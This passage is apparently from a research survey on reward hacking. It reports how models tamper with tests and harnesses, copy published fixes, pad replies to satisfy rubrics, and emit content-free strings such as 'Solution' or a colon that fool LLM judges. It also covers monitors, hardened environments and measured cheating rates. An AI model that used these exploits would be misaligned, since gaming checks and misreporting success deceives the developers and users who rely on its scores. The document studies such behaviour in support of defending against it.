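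| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Tampering with the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Tampering with the test harness | 8.3% | 41.5% |

The team concludes that its precautions made tampering less rewarding, while copying was still rewarded. That is plausible, but the table can't establish it. An agent may tamper mainly when it is stuck, in which case those attempts would have had a low pass rate even without the precautions.

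The team then trained a model with a monitor that examined every command, file and web page in an attempt and reduced the reward for suspicious shortcuts. Another agent regularly reviewed new attempts so that the team could add fresh tricks to the monitor's list. The averages on three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, were:

| | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
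|---|---|---|
| Passed with no flagged behaviour | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed with flagged behaviour | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The model trained without the monitor scored higher on the tests in all three versions, but the model trained with the monitor did better when only unflagged passes were counted. In the run without the monitor, unflagged passes fell sharply late in training, even though the overall pass rate could stay high. This differs from the MBPP result, perhaps because an agent with web access can learn to find the published fix, a strategy that works on many tasks.

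The same monitor shaped the reward and produced the scores, so a shortcut it couldn't detect would count as honest work in the table. Conversely, a copied repair may work well. Developers have good reason to reject it in training because they want a model that can repair software nobody has fixed yet, but a customer with a broken program might be happy with the copy.

### When correct code fails

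SWE-bench also shows how tests can be too strict. An agent gets a bug report and has to change the project's code to fix the bug. Some tests check that the bug is gone, and others check that the rest of the program still works. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which presented a cleaned-up selection of the tasks, warned that the tests were often too specific and sometimes unrelated to the reported bug.

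The selection still had this problem. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports an audit of 27.6% of the tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that rejected working solutions. This rate can't be applied to the rest of the benchmark because of how the tasks were chosen, but it means that at least 16% of all the tasks were faulty. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so faulty tests may have accounted for much of the apparent gap to a perfect score.

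These false negatives arise because the tests come from one programmer's solution. Suppose the programmer added a function called `clean_name` and tested it directly. An agent that repairs the same fault inside an existing function will fail, although users would see no difference. An agent that remembers the original code can still pass. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI's other reason for dropping the benchmark was that models had seen some of the problems in training.

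Tests that reject every honest solution can also make hacking worse, because they leave training with nothing to reinforce except tampering, copying and lucky matches with the tests' hidden details. *The Verification Horizon* found that badly specified tasks were far more common among those its model never solved than among those it usually solved. A task with a very low pass rate may therefore be broken rather than hard. When the Qwen Team removed tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests, reinforcement learning gave better results on two of three benchmarks and similar results on the third.

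Adding tests is a risky way to repair a weak suite, as the faulty MBPP+ answers showed. In another attempt, a language model wrote new tests for 11 faulty tasks. The reference solutions failed 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result.

The replacement benchmark has also needed an audit. OpenAI first recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* reports that leading models' pass rate on the benchmark's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. OpenAI has since checked SWE-Bench Pro for faulty tasks too.

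### Would the maintainer accept it?

A project may not want a repair even if it works on every input. The repair may duplicate existing code or ignore the project's conventions, and somebody will have to maintain it for years. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) propose the more demanding question of whether the project's maintainer would merge the change (accept it into the project). FrontierCode is a benchmark from Cognition, which makes coding agents.

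Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes grading each change with hidden tests, as SWE-bench does, and with a rubric written by maintainers. The rubric covers correct behaviour, damage to existing features, code cleanliness and respect for the project's conventions. Cognition released a second version, FrontierCode 2.0, in October 2026. The best result in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) was 49.1%, by Fable 5.2.

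The rubric narrows the specification gap by including things that maintainers care about and tests miss, but the verifier still only approximates intent. FrontierCode predicts the maintainer's decision from criteria written in advance, and a maintainer might reject a change for a reason that isn't in the rubric. The maintainer's actual decision would define success if the request were only to get a change merged, but most people who ask for a repair want more than that.

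## Model graders and rubrics

FrontierCode adds a rubric to its tests, but for many requests developers can't write tests at all. If someone asks about a twisted ankle, no answer key covers every good reply, and no test can establish whether a reply is accurate, clear and safe. To train a model on such requests, developers can list what a good reply should contain and have a second language model check the reply for each item.

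### From criteria to a score

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out the usual arithmetic. Every prompt has its own rubric, a list of criteria with weights. A positive weight marks something the reply should do, and a negative weight marks something it should avoid. The grader reads the prompt, the reply and the rubric, and decides whether each criterion holds. The reward is

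(total weight of the positive criteria that hold + total size of the negative weights whose criteria don't hold) ÷ total size of all the weights

which always lies between 0 and 1.

In an invented case, someone who twisted an ankle an hour ago and can still walk on it asks whether to get an X-ray. A short reply says that an X-ray is probably unnecessary, that being unable to take four steps would be a reason to get one, and that a doctor should look at the ankle if it gets worse. A padded reply says the same and adds a page about ice, bandages and keeping the foot up. It also wrongly recommends a hot bath to bring down the swelling, when heat tends to make fresh swelling worse.

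| Criterion | Weight | Short reply | Padded reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says when an ankle needs an X-ray | 4 | Holds: 4 | Holds: 4 |
| Lists at least three ways to reduce swelling | 3 | Doesn't hold: 0 | Holds: 3 |
| Advises seeing a doctor if it gets worse | 2 | Holds: 2 | Holds: 2 |
| Contains a false medical statement | −1 | Doesn't hold: 1 | Holds: 0 |
| Reward | | 7 ÷ 10 = 0.7 | 9 ÷ 10 = 0.9 |

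The worse reply scores higher even though the grader judged every criterion correctly. If DeepSeek's algorithm compared only these two replies, the padded one would get an advantage of +1 and the short one −1. The short reply would score higher only if the penalty for a false statement were larger than 3, the value of the unrequested list.

A rubric can define success in an exam that awards marks by a published scheme. But someone with a sore ankle wants good advice, and a rubric that gives credit for naming three remedies only approximates that intent. This is a specification gap. If the grader also misapplied the rubric, for instance by giving credit for three remedies to a reply that mentions only ice and a bandage, that would be an implementation gap.

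### Weak and strong graders

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI designed an experiment to measure the two gaps separately. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 12,500 medical prompts, once with a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), which costs substantially more to run. They did the same with about 19,800 science prompts. All other training settings were the same.

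A panel of three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the replies against the same rubrics but had no influence on training. Any difference between the panel's scores and the training grader's must therefore come from how the graders apply the rubrics.

The researchers first compared each grader with the panel's majority on replies from the untrained model. Then, every 25 training steps, they measured what share of the criteria the grader had just begun to credit, by weight, were rejected by all three panel members.

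| Training run | Agreement with the panel beforehand | Criteria wrongly credited beforehand | New credits the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak grader, medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak grader, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong grader, medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend |
| Strong grader, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

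The model did improve somewhat when trained with the weak grader. On the medical prompts, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to a peak of 0.38 at step 250, then slipped to 0.36, while the weak grader's own score kept rising to the end. The share of rejected credits can rise because real gains run out or because false ones increase, and both seem to have happened here. Two larger Qwen models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed a similar rise of about 25 percentage points with the weak grader.

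HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, showed the same difference between graders. The model trained with the weak grader improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain. The model trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 and stayed close to that level.

Most of the graders' errors were of three kinds, which the ankle example can illustrate:

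- *Partial credit for a compound criterion* (36.0% of cases). The criterion asks for three remedies, and the grader accepts two.
- *Treating the implicit as explicit* (34.6%). The reply never says when to get an X-ray, but the grader infers it from a remark about serious injuries.
- *Imprecise matching* (29.4%). The reply discusses X-rays in general, and the grader accepts this as advice on when to get one.

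The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. This looks different from the coding runs, in which a model found one bug and used it everywhere. Here, training produced more of the ordinary mistakes that graders make when they interpret answers generously.

Vague criteria can explain only a small part of the disagreement. Two careful readers may differ over whether a sentence "discusses" treatment, but each panel member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria.

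### When the grader is right and the rubric is incomplete

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a specification gap by asking the same three panel models to compare replies from before and after training, this time without the rubric. In the medical run with the strong grader, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't.

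There were 432 prompts on which both methods produced a winner by majority vote. On 304 of them, the rubric favoured the trained model and the judges without a rubric favoured the untrained one. The opposite disagreement occurred on only eight. The judges' average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what changed:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
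| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics may explain why. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, those that reward a reply for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that check for errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%, for the second. The largest increase was in safety disclaimers, which are easy to add to any reply.

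Replies also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Among replies to the same prompt, those that met more of the criteria for including something tended to make more factual claims and more false ones, but the share of claims that were false did not tend to be higher. The model may have made more errors mainly because it said more. The evidence is correlational, and nobody in this study trained a model on a rebalanced rubric to see whether the problem went away.

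Listing what a medical reply should mention is easier than listing every way it could mislead, so a rubric's author will tend to leave out penalties. A better grader can't supply the missing penalties, but it did reduce the loss in quality. On GPT-5.4's ratings, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak medical grader and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak grader and 0.31 with the strong one. Even in the best of the four runs, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons made without a rubric.

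### Detecting when improvement stops

Running three leading models on every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a measure that needs no outside judge, the *self-internalization gap*. It compares how the model writes with and without access to the rubric.

The researchers put the rubric in the model's prompt and sample ten replies. They then compute how probable the same model finds each of those replies with the rubric in the prompt and without it. The gap is

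average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

Suppose the averages are −1.3 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, a gap of −0.4. If training teaches the model to cover the rubric's points by default, the gap approaches zero.

In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak graders, the gap stopped closing partway through training and was at its best within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The weak graders' own scores didn't help locate that peak, because they were highest at or near the end of training.

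The measure works because the model already follows a rubric well when given one in its prompt. The panel gave the untrained medical model 0.75 when it had the rubric, about twice the best score that training with the weak grader achieved without the rubric in the prompt. Replies written with the rubric stayed at about that quality throughout training, which made them a stable target.

For the same reason, the measure only shows when the model stops becoming more like one that follows the rubric. This is useful if the grader is misapplying the rubric, but it can't reveal that the rubric omits something. In the medical run with the strong grader, the gap kept closing to the last checkpoint, although the replies had become worse according to the judges without a rubric.

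### Answers with no content

Unlike a rules engine for chess, a model grader can be manipulated by the output it judges, because that output appears alongside the grader's instructions in the text it reads. Mahmoud and colleagues mention earlier work in which models fooled rubric graders by adding long evaluations of their own replies.

Much simpler text can also fool a model grader. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) describes a training run in which Qwen2.5-72B graded a model's answers by comparing them with reference answers. The run collapsed as the model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and contained only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the grader kept marking as correct.

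The researchers then tried ten such strings, including a blank space and a colon, on a range of judges and five sets of questions. They also measured how well the judges agreed with people on ordinary answers, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Empty answers accepted, on average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
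| Llama 3 70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Qwen2.5-72B's judgments matched people's almost as well as GPT-4o's did, but it accepted empty answers more than four times as often. Agreement with people on ordinary answers therefore poorly predicted how a judge would handle the unusual answers that training might produce. The same was true of the answer checker that accepted "{".

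The researchers trained their own judge, Master-RM-7B, on 160,000 graded answers plus 20,000 opening sentences cut from real solutions and labelled as wrong. None of the ten test strings was in the training data, so the judge had learned more than a list of banned phrases. But the strings all resemble one another, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of attack.

Asking a judge to reason first and taking a majority of five votes didn't reliably help. It lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average rate to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's to 40.4%. Hiding the question from the judge, leaving only the response and the reference answer, worked much better in mathematics. On one set of school problems, Qwen2.5-72B's rate fell from 87.6% to zero. Perhaps a judge that sees the question solves it and then approves its own solution. On general reasoning questions, where a judge often needs the question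 to understand the answer, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

A judge's weakness matters in training only if the policy writes the string that triggers it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) audits judges in the same configuration that later supplies the reward. For one judge and two families of strings, the audit predicted fewer than 0.17 rewarded responses per training step (about one every six steps), even on the hard problems where the policy wrote such strings most often. The researchers considered this too rare to justify a training run.

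### DeepSeek's limited use of learned rewards

DeepSeek ruled out learned reward models for reasoning tasks, whether they scored final answers or intermediate steps, because of reward hacking and the resources needed to retrain them. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe this decision in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the journal version of the company's report.

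This caution limited DeepSeek's use of reinforcement learning on tasks such as writing, where no reliable rule can check the output. For those tasks, DeepSeek relied on examples prepared with human annotators and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues call scaling up reinforcement learning on such tasks an open challenge.

The brief use of learned rewards seems to have been worthwhile. During the final stage of training, DeepSeek-R1's score on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general requests, rose from 62.1 to 87.6, and its Codeforces rating rose from 1,746 to 2,029. That stage also included rule-based rewards for reasoning, so the gains can't all be attributed to the learned rewards. AlpacaEval also uses a model as its judge, so part of the first gain could reflect preferences that model judges share. Still, 400 steps with a learned reward did not visibly harm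 coding, whereas DeepSeek had seen contest performance fall in a longer run against its helpfulness model.

### Critics that look for the worst fault

If a fixed list of criteria always leaves something out, a developer can train another model to look for what is missing. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, start from the idea that an output is correct only if it meets every relevant criterion. If R(c) is 1 when the output meets criterion c and 0 otherwise, then

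correct = the minimum of R(c) over all criteria c

A single failure makes the minimum zero, so there is no need to check everything if something can find the failure. In their method, a *critic* model reads each output and names one fact or test case that it expects to fail, and an external validator checks only that point. If the output fails, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the model that wrote the output gets 0. If the output passes, the rewards are reversed. Both models train together, so the critic has to keep finding new faults.

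Wu and colleagues tested this on biographies of eight sentences. The validator was FactScore, a tool that checks claims against Wikipedia. With Qwen3-8B as the starting model, the results were:

| Method | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 22.51 | 11.97 | 65.3% | None |
| Learned reward model | 23.31 | 8.92 | 72.3% | None |
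| Validator checks every fact | 25.10 | 3.84 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| Critic chooses what to check | 24.33 | 3.03 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

The critic's main advantage is that it matched or slightly beat exhaustive checking with less than a fifth of the checks. However, FactScore supplied both the training reward and the final scores, so any errors it makes would count in the method's favour. In programming, the gains were small. The critic's method averaged 56.6 over several benchmarks, compared with 55.9 for training on a fixed set of tests and 55.1 for the starting model, although it used only 9% as many problems as the fixed-test training.

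When the smaller Qwen3-4B was trained against a frozen critic, 82.5% of the facts in its biographies were correct, slightly more than the 81.7% with a critic that kept learning. But against the frozen critic, the model learned to say less. Its number of correct facts fell from 19.6 to 17.8, while with the learning critic it rose to 21.6. Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics pushed towards saying more because they mostly rewarded content, whereas this critic only punished mistakes.

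The validator must also be reliable. When Wu and colleagues replaced its verdicts with random ones, the share of correct facts ended slightly lower than it started. A critic can narrow the specification gap by finding requirements that nobody wrote down, but the validator's errors remain.

### Rubrics that change during training

Other methods keep the rubric but revise it as the model improves. *EvoRubrics* (2026) argues for doing this from the start of a run, because a rubric can be so strict for a weak model that every reply gets a similar low score. This leaves the model little to learn from and encourages superficial shortcuts. The method trains a rubric writer alongside the policy, so that the criteria become finer as the replies get better.

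Criteria can also become too easy. If every reply in a group meets a criterion, the criterion adds the same amount to each score, and that amount cancels out when the algorithm subtracts the group's mean. *RARE* (2026) replaces such criteria with checks on the differences that remain between the replies, and leaves the other criteria and the maximum score unchanged.

Neither change is aimed only at hacking. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a method called DR Tulu that deals with hacking more directly. It monitors training for new exploits and adds negative criteria that describe them. This should help with the shortage of penalties that Mahmoud and colleagues found, although it can add a penalty only after a person or model has noticed the behaviour.

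*Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step, so the rubric the policy trains against keeps changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues that such methods leave the rubric's defects in place, and tries to repair them before training. The quality of the original rubric does seem to matter. Zhang et al. (2026), in *Chasing the Tail*, found that rubrics written to separate excellent replies from good ones substantially reduced over-optimisation.

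The evidence that revising rubrics improves the trained model is encouraging but hard to interpret. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) reports an average of 73.0 on eight benchmarks, higher than the other methods tested, which included fixed rubrics written by GPT-4.1 and three other methods that revise rubrics during training. This average can't show which gap became smaller, or whether a better fixed rubric would have improved the model as much.

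### Are the outside judges any better?

Most of this evidence compares one model's judgement with another's, and the outside judges are approximating verifiers too. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a simple way to see the problem. It treats a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Subtracting the panel's score from the training grader's leaves the difference between their biases, because true quality cancels and the noise averages out. If both overrate long replies by 0.2 and the training grader also overrates vague ones by 0.1, the measured gap for a long, vague reply is 0.1, although the training grader overrates it by 0.3. If the panel instead underrated long replies, the gap would be larger than the training grader's error.

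Mahmoud and colleagues accept that their panel isn't ground truth, and they compared it with medical and scientific experts on about 3,200 judgements in each field. On a measure that weights passes and fails equally, the panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100. The weak grader scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, which supports treating it as worse than the panel. But the strong grader scored 80.2 and 80.1, about the same as the panel's members, so these results give no reason to believe the panel over the strong grader when it rejects a credit that grader gave. The 15% to 28% of new credits that the panel rejected may therefore include many that an expert would have allowed.

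The comparisons made without a rubric have a different weakness, because the judges' instructions were close to being a second rubric. The judges were told to rate five qualities, including conciseness, and to score a long reply with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. That is a reasonable view of medical advice, but judges who followed these instructions were likely to penalise what the first rubric had encouraged. The experts had checked the panel's grading of single criteria but not its overall preferences.

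Asking model judges for explanations may not help much. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) attached superficial cues to otherwise identical replies and found that the cues swayed the judges but didn't appear in their explanations. This also casts some doubt on Mahmoud and colleagues' list of grader errors, because they compiled it partly from the graders' explanations.

The objection weakens the exact figures more than the overall result. With the weak grader, HealthBench's doctor-written criteria and the self-internalization gap both showed a peak partway through training, and the latter uses no outside judge. Reply length, which nearly tripled, is a plain count and needs no judge either. *Rubric Dropout* sensibly doesn't interpret the size of the gap between its own two judges.

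The objection also doesn't suggest that a rubric defines success. If two judges disagree about whether a hot bath reduces swelling, one of them is wrong, and which one doesn't depend on the rubric.

Researchers can avoid part of the problem by planting a known bias in the training judge, as *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* does. They then know what the policy might exploit and can measure that exploitation without relying on another judge's quality scores. This works only for the biases they plant, which may be easier to exploit or detect than the ones a judge already has.

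## Access to the verifier, task difficulty and model ability as rival predictors

The weak and strong medical graders applied the same rubrics, which only approximated good advice, but replies got much worse with the weak grader. The amount of reward hacking must therefore depend on more than whether a verifier defines success. Researchers have studied other predictors: access to the verifier, the model and its training, task difficulty, and the model's ability to find an exploit.

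The chance that a model cheats on a task is the product of three factors:

P(cheats) = P(the check has a hole) × P(the model finds it, if there is one) × P(the model uses it, if it has found it)

The distinction between verifiers that define success and those that approximate intent affects only whether a hole exists, because a verifier that defines success leaves no gap between what it checks and what was intended. Factors that predict whether models find or use holes can therefore add to this distinction. Access to the verifier is more of a rival, because it also predicts where the holes will be.

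Nearly all the evidence comes from deployment (tests of finished models), so it applies to training only indirectly.

### Reading and changing the check

A model can have two kinds of access to a verifier. It may be able to change the check or its surroundings, in which case the verifier is exposed. It may also be able to read the scoring code or the expected answers, even when the verifier is sealed. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a test with information the test's designers didn't intend it to have.

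In June 2025, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* compared cheating in deployment on two sets of tasks. On HCAST, a broad collection of software tasks, an early version of OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench, which tests research engineering, it cheated more than 43 times as often, which implies a rate of about 30%. On one RE-Bench task, it cheated in every run.

METR suggests the reason may be that o3 could see the entire scoring function on RE-Bench, which made the function easier to bypass and may have led the model to consider doing so. But METR also points out that RE-Bench tasks may be harder and that the two sets of tasks used different scaffolding (the software that lets a model act as an agent), so we can't tell from the comparison which explanation is right.

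METR also looked for cheating differently in HCAST and RE-Bench. For HCAST, another model flagged suspicious runs for people to review. For RE-Bench, METR's staff started with unusually high scores, then read every run in the three groups of tasks where those scores had exposed cheating. When METR tried both methods on an older Claude model, they found five cases in total. The flagging model caught four, and checking high scores found three. That is a tiny sample, but errors of this size couldn't produce a 43-fold difference.

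Access to the verifier doesn't make everyone cheat. METR also had people attempt its tasks, offering them money for good scores, and knows of only one who cheated the way the models did. But people had easier ways to cheat, and a few started their clocks late.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* is a better test of access because it changes the environment while keeping the tasks and models the same. It gives 13 finished models four kinds of work: building a data pipeline, investigating server logs, speeding up a program and reconstructing a dataset from several files. Every task has an honest solution. A grader recomputes the answers on hidden data. Separate rules are used to detect six kinds of cheating in the logs, such as taking answers from files not mentioned in the task or skipping required steps, so a run can be both correct and dishonest.

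The standard environment follows common practice, with grading scripts and related files in the model's workspace. The benchmark then adds four protections, first one at a time and then all together:

| Protection | Runs with cheating | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | |
| Randomise intermediate outputs | 5.2% | 20.0% |
| Verify each step | 4.4% | 32.3% |
| Remove files the task doesn't need | 4.1% | 36.9% |
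| Protect the grading files and reject malformed output | 3.8% | 41.5% |
| All four | 0.8% | 87.7% |

The models' success rate fell only slightly, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Models that could no longer use a shortcut seem mostly to have done the work instead, although some of the shortcuts would probably have failed the hidden grading anyway.

This is strong evidence that the environment matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of access, because verifying each step also makes the criterion of success stricter and so narrows a specification gap. The two protections that mainly restrict access, removing files and protecting the grader, each had a substantial effect alone. The remaining 0.8% is low for a finished model, but training could amplify it, as in the worked example with the harder prompt.

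Instructions can also change behaviour while access to the verifier stays the same. In *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, o3 cheated in all ten runs of one RE-Bench task. Adding a sentence that ruled out the exploit made no difference, but a warning that cheating would lead to disqualification reduced the count to three in ten. METR's earlier instruction not to cheat had almost no effect over 20 runs of the same task, so the wording may matter a great deal. The replication used few runs and a single AI judge.

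### Before and after reinforcement learning

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* also reports the 0.6% rate for DeepSeek-V3 (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and the 13.9% rate for DeepSeek-R1-Zero (10.0% to 18.5%). The two intervals do not overlap.

This pair shows that later training mattered, but not which part of it. R1-Zero's lack of instruction training might be enough to make it skip a required step. The benchmark reports a similar difference in each of the four kinds of work, but this breakdown adds little because some of its rates, such as 0.4%, are too fine to come from the 60 graded steps per model that it describes for each kind.

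*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compares four pairs of open models, each with one model from before reinforcement learning and one from after it. The eight test settings, which include customer service, data entry, sales and programming, let a model score well by doing something its users wouldn't want. In all four pairs, the model with more reinforcement learning cheated more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%.

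This suite also tested DeepSeek-V3, along with DeepSeek-R1, which had instruction training as well as reinforcement learning. R1 cheated 56% more often than V3, whereas R1-Zero's rate in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* was 23 times V3's. The tests are too different to compare directly, but one would expect this pattern if R1-Zero's lack of instruction training explained part of its behaviour.

The increase was much larger in the coding settings (301% on average) than in the others (43%). All the models had trained on mathematics and coding problems with automatic checks, so they may have learned to exploit such checks and continued to do so in these settings. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also consider that reinforcement learning may teach a general style of reasoning that makes cheating more likely, even if no exploit was ever rewarded. They couldn't examine the leading models' training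 data to determine which explanation is right. Better verifiers in training should prevent the cheating if it came from rewarded exploits, but even a verifier that defines success might not prevent it if it came from the style of reasoning.

Model ability probably explains some of the increase as well. In complicated settings such as data entry, some models from before reinforcement learning couldn't get far enough to cheat.

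### Twenty models in the same scenarios

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, shows how much finished models can differ under the same checks. It runs 20 models through the same 25 scenarios and averages the share of runs in which each one cheats. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%.

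Every model faced the same verifiers, so no property of the verifiers can explain this range. The developer doesn't fully explain it either. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, and Anthropic's rates fell from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5.

Small differences between models mean little, because the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 alone runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also defines cheating broadly. In one scenario, an agent assigned to free up storage deleted a file that another team was still using, which could be carelessness. Gray Swan keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data, but this also makes it harder for outsiders to judge such cases. The company pays for the public tests itself and sells private evaluations to AI developers.

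In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a much narrower range in cybersecurity tests of five finished models. Rates of attempted cheating ran from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*). AISI regards these figures as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cases. It attributes the behaviour largely to training techniques, including alignment training, and not just to ability.

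A model's record helps predict what it will do next but doesn't explain why. It gives a developer about to start a training run an estimate of how often the model already hacks. The developer still has to know which holes the new verifier has, so the record supplements the distinction between defining success and approximating intent.

### Harder work

In the ideal training run, hacks take over most easily on tasks that the model rarely solves honestly. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* looked for a similar effect in deployment by making its tasks harder, with more data, tighter limits and additional hidden checks. The median honest solution needed 23 tool calls on the hard versions, up from 12. The cheating rate rose for all 13 models, by 4.6 percentage points on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 0% to 1.8%, and R1-Zero's from 13.9% to 22.3%.

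The benchmark's explanation is that longer honest work makes shortcuts more attractive, since the opportunities to cheat stayed the same. Those opportunities may have increased slightly, because the hard versions also contained more decoy files, which the benchmark's access policy counts among the things an agent might exploit. The choice of model mattered more than this increase in difficulty. V3 cheated in 3.9% of runs on the hard versions, still far below R1-Zero's rate on the standard ones.

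When the benchmark linked tasks into chains, cheating rose sharply at the fifth step, the first where the grader uses data the model can't see. From that step on, the model can't confirm that its own work is right. Each model ran only five chains of each length, so the evidence is limited. This result and METR's suggestion that a *visible* scoring function encourages cheating could both be true, despite the apparent conflict. Seeing the scoring code can reveal an easy way to pass, while not seeing the test data makes honest success less certain.

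The eight-setting suite complicates the claim that task difficulty predicts cheating. Two of its settings use programming problems in which one test expects a wrong answer, so a correct program always fails. The easy problems were among the suite's most exploited settings, although models should cheat more on the hard ones if difficulty alone drove cheating. A model passes only if it satisfies both the faulty test and all the sound ones, and it is more likely to satisfy the sound ones when the problem is easy. A harder task should therefore increase cheating only if it makes honest work harder without making the exploit equally hard.

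### Finding a hole and using it

A more capable model can find more exploits, but it can also solve more tasks without them. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 had almost the same success rates on the standard tasks, 88.5% and 87.9%. Opus never cheated, while o3 cheated in 11.8% of runs.

Extra reasoning has a similarly mixed effect. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested six models at two levels of reasoning effort. All six cheated more at the higher level, but the error bars overlapped for three. Every model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced cheating. Two Claude models cheated at least as much with no reasoning as at high effort.

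EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* gives the best evidence for separating ability from willingness. EleutherAI wrote roughly 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploitable check, along with a secure check that detects when a model has used an exploit. It then trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters by reinforcement learning on the exploitable checks.

The researchers expected the models to learn to hack, but despite many changes to the setup, they learned very slowly or not at all unless prompted to look for exploits. In one run, the difference between the two checks' rewards grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. Part of that difference came from honest attempts with bugs that the exploitable check missed. Longer runs might have produced more hacking, but the group could not afford them.

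The group next trained larger models to imitate examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13 kinds. This was a test of finished models, with no further reward:

| Model | Exploited the check when told to look for exploits | Exploited it without being told |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | About 35% | Under 5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | About 35% | About 25% |

Every check in this test had a hole, so a model's rate when told to look for one roughly estimates how often it can find one. Dividing its rate without that instruction by its rate with it estimates how often the model uses a hole it can find, which is about 70% for GPT-OSS and less than 15% for Qwen. This doesn't separate ability from use exactly, because a model that isn't told to look may never notice a hole it could have found. Still, two models with equal ability differed at least fivefold in how often they cheated.

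EleutherAI suspects that Qwen's reluctance also explains the slow learning in its training runs, but a smaller Qwen3 model learned to hack within about 100 steps in the LeetCode experiment, so reluctance can't be the whole explanation. A single exploit worked on every problem in that experiment, whereas each of EleutherAI's exploits worked against only one kind of check, so a success on one problem often gave the model nothing to reuse on the next. EleutherAI varied the mix of exploits without much effect, but the difference between the two experiments suggests that the number of tasks a single exploit works on is a separate predictor of hacking in training.

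### Where access and the distinction disagree

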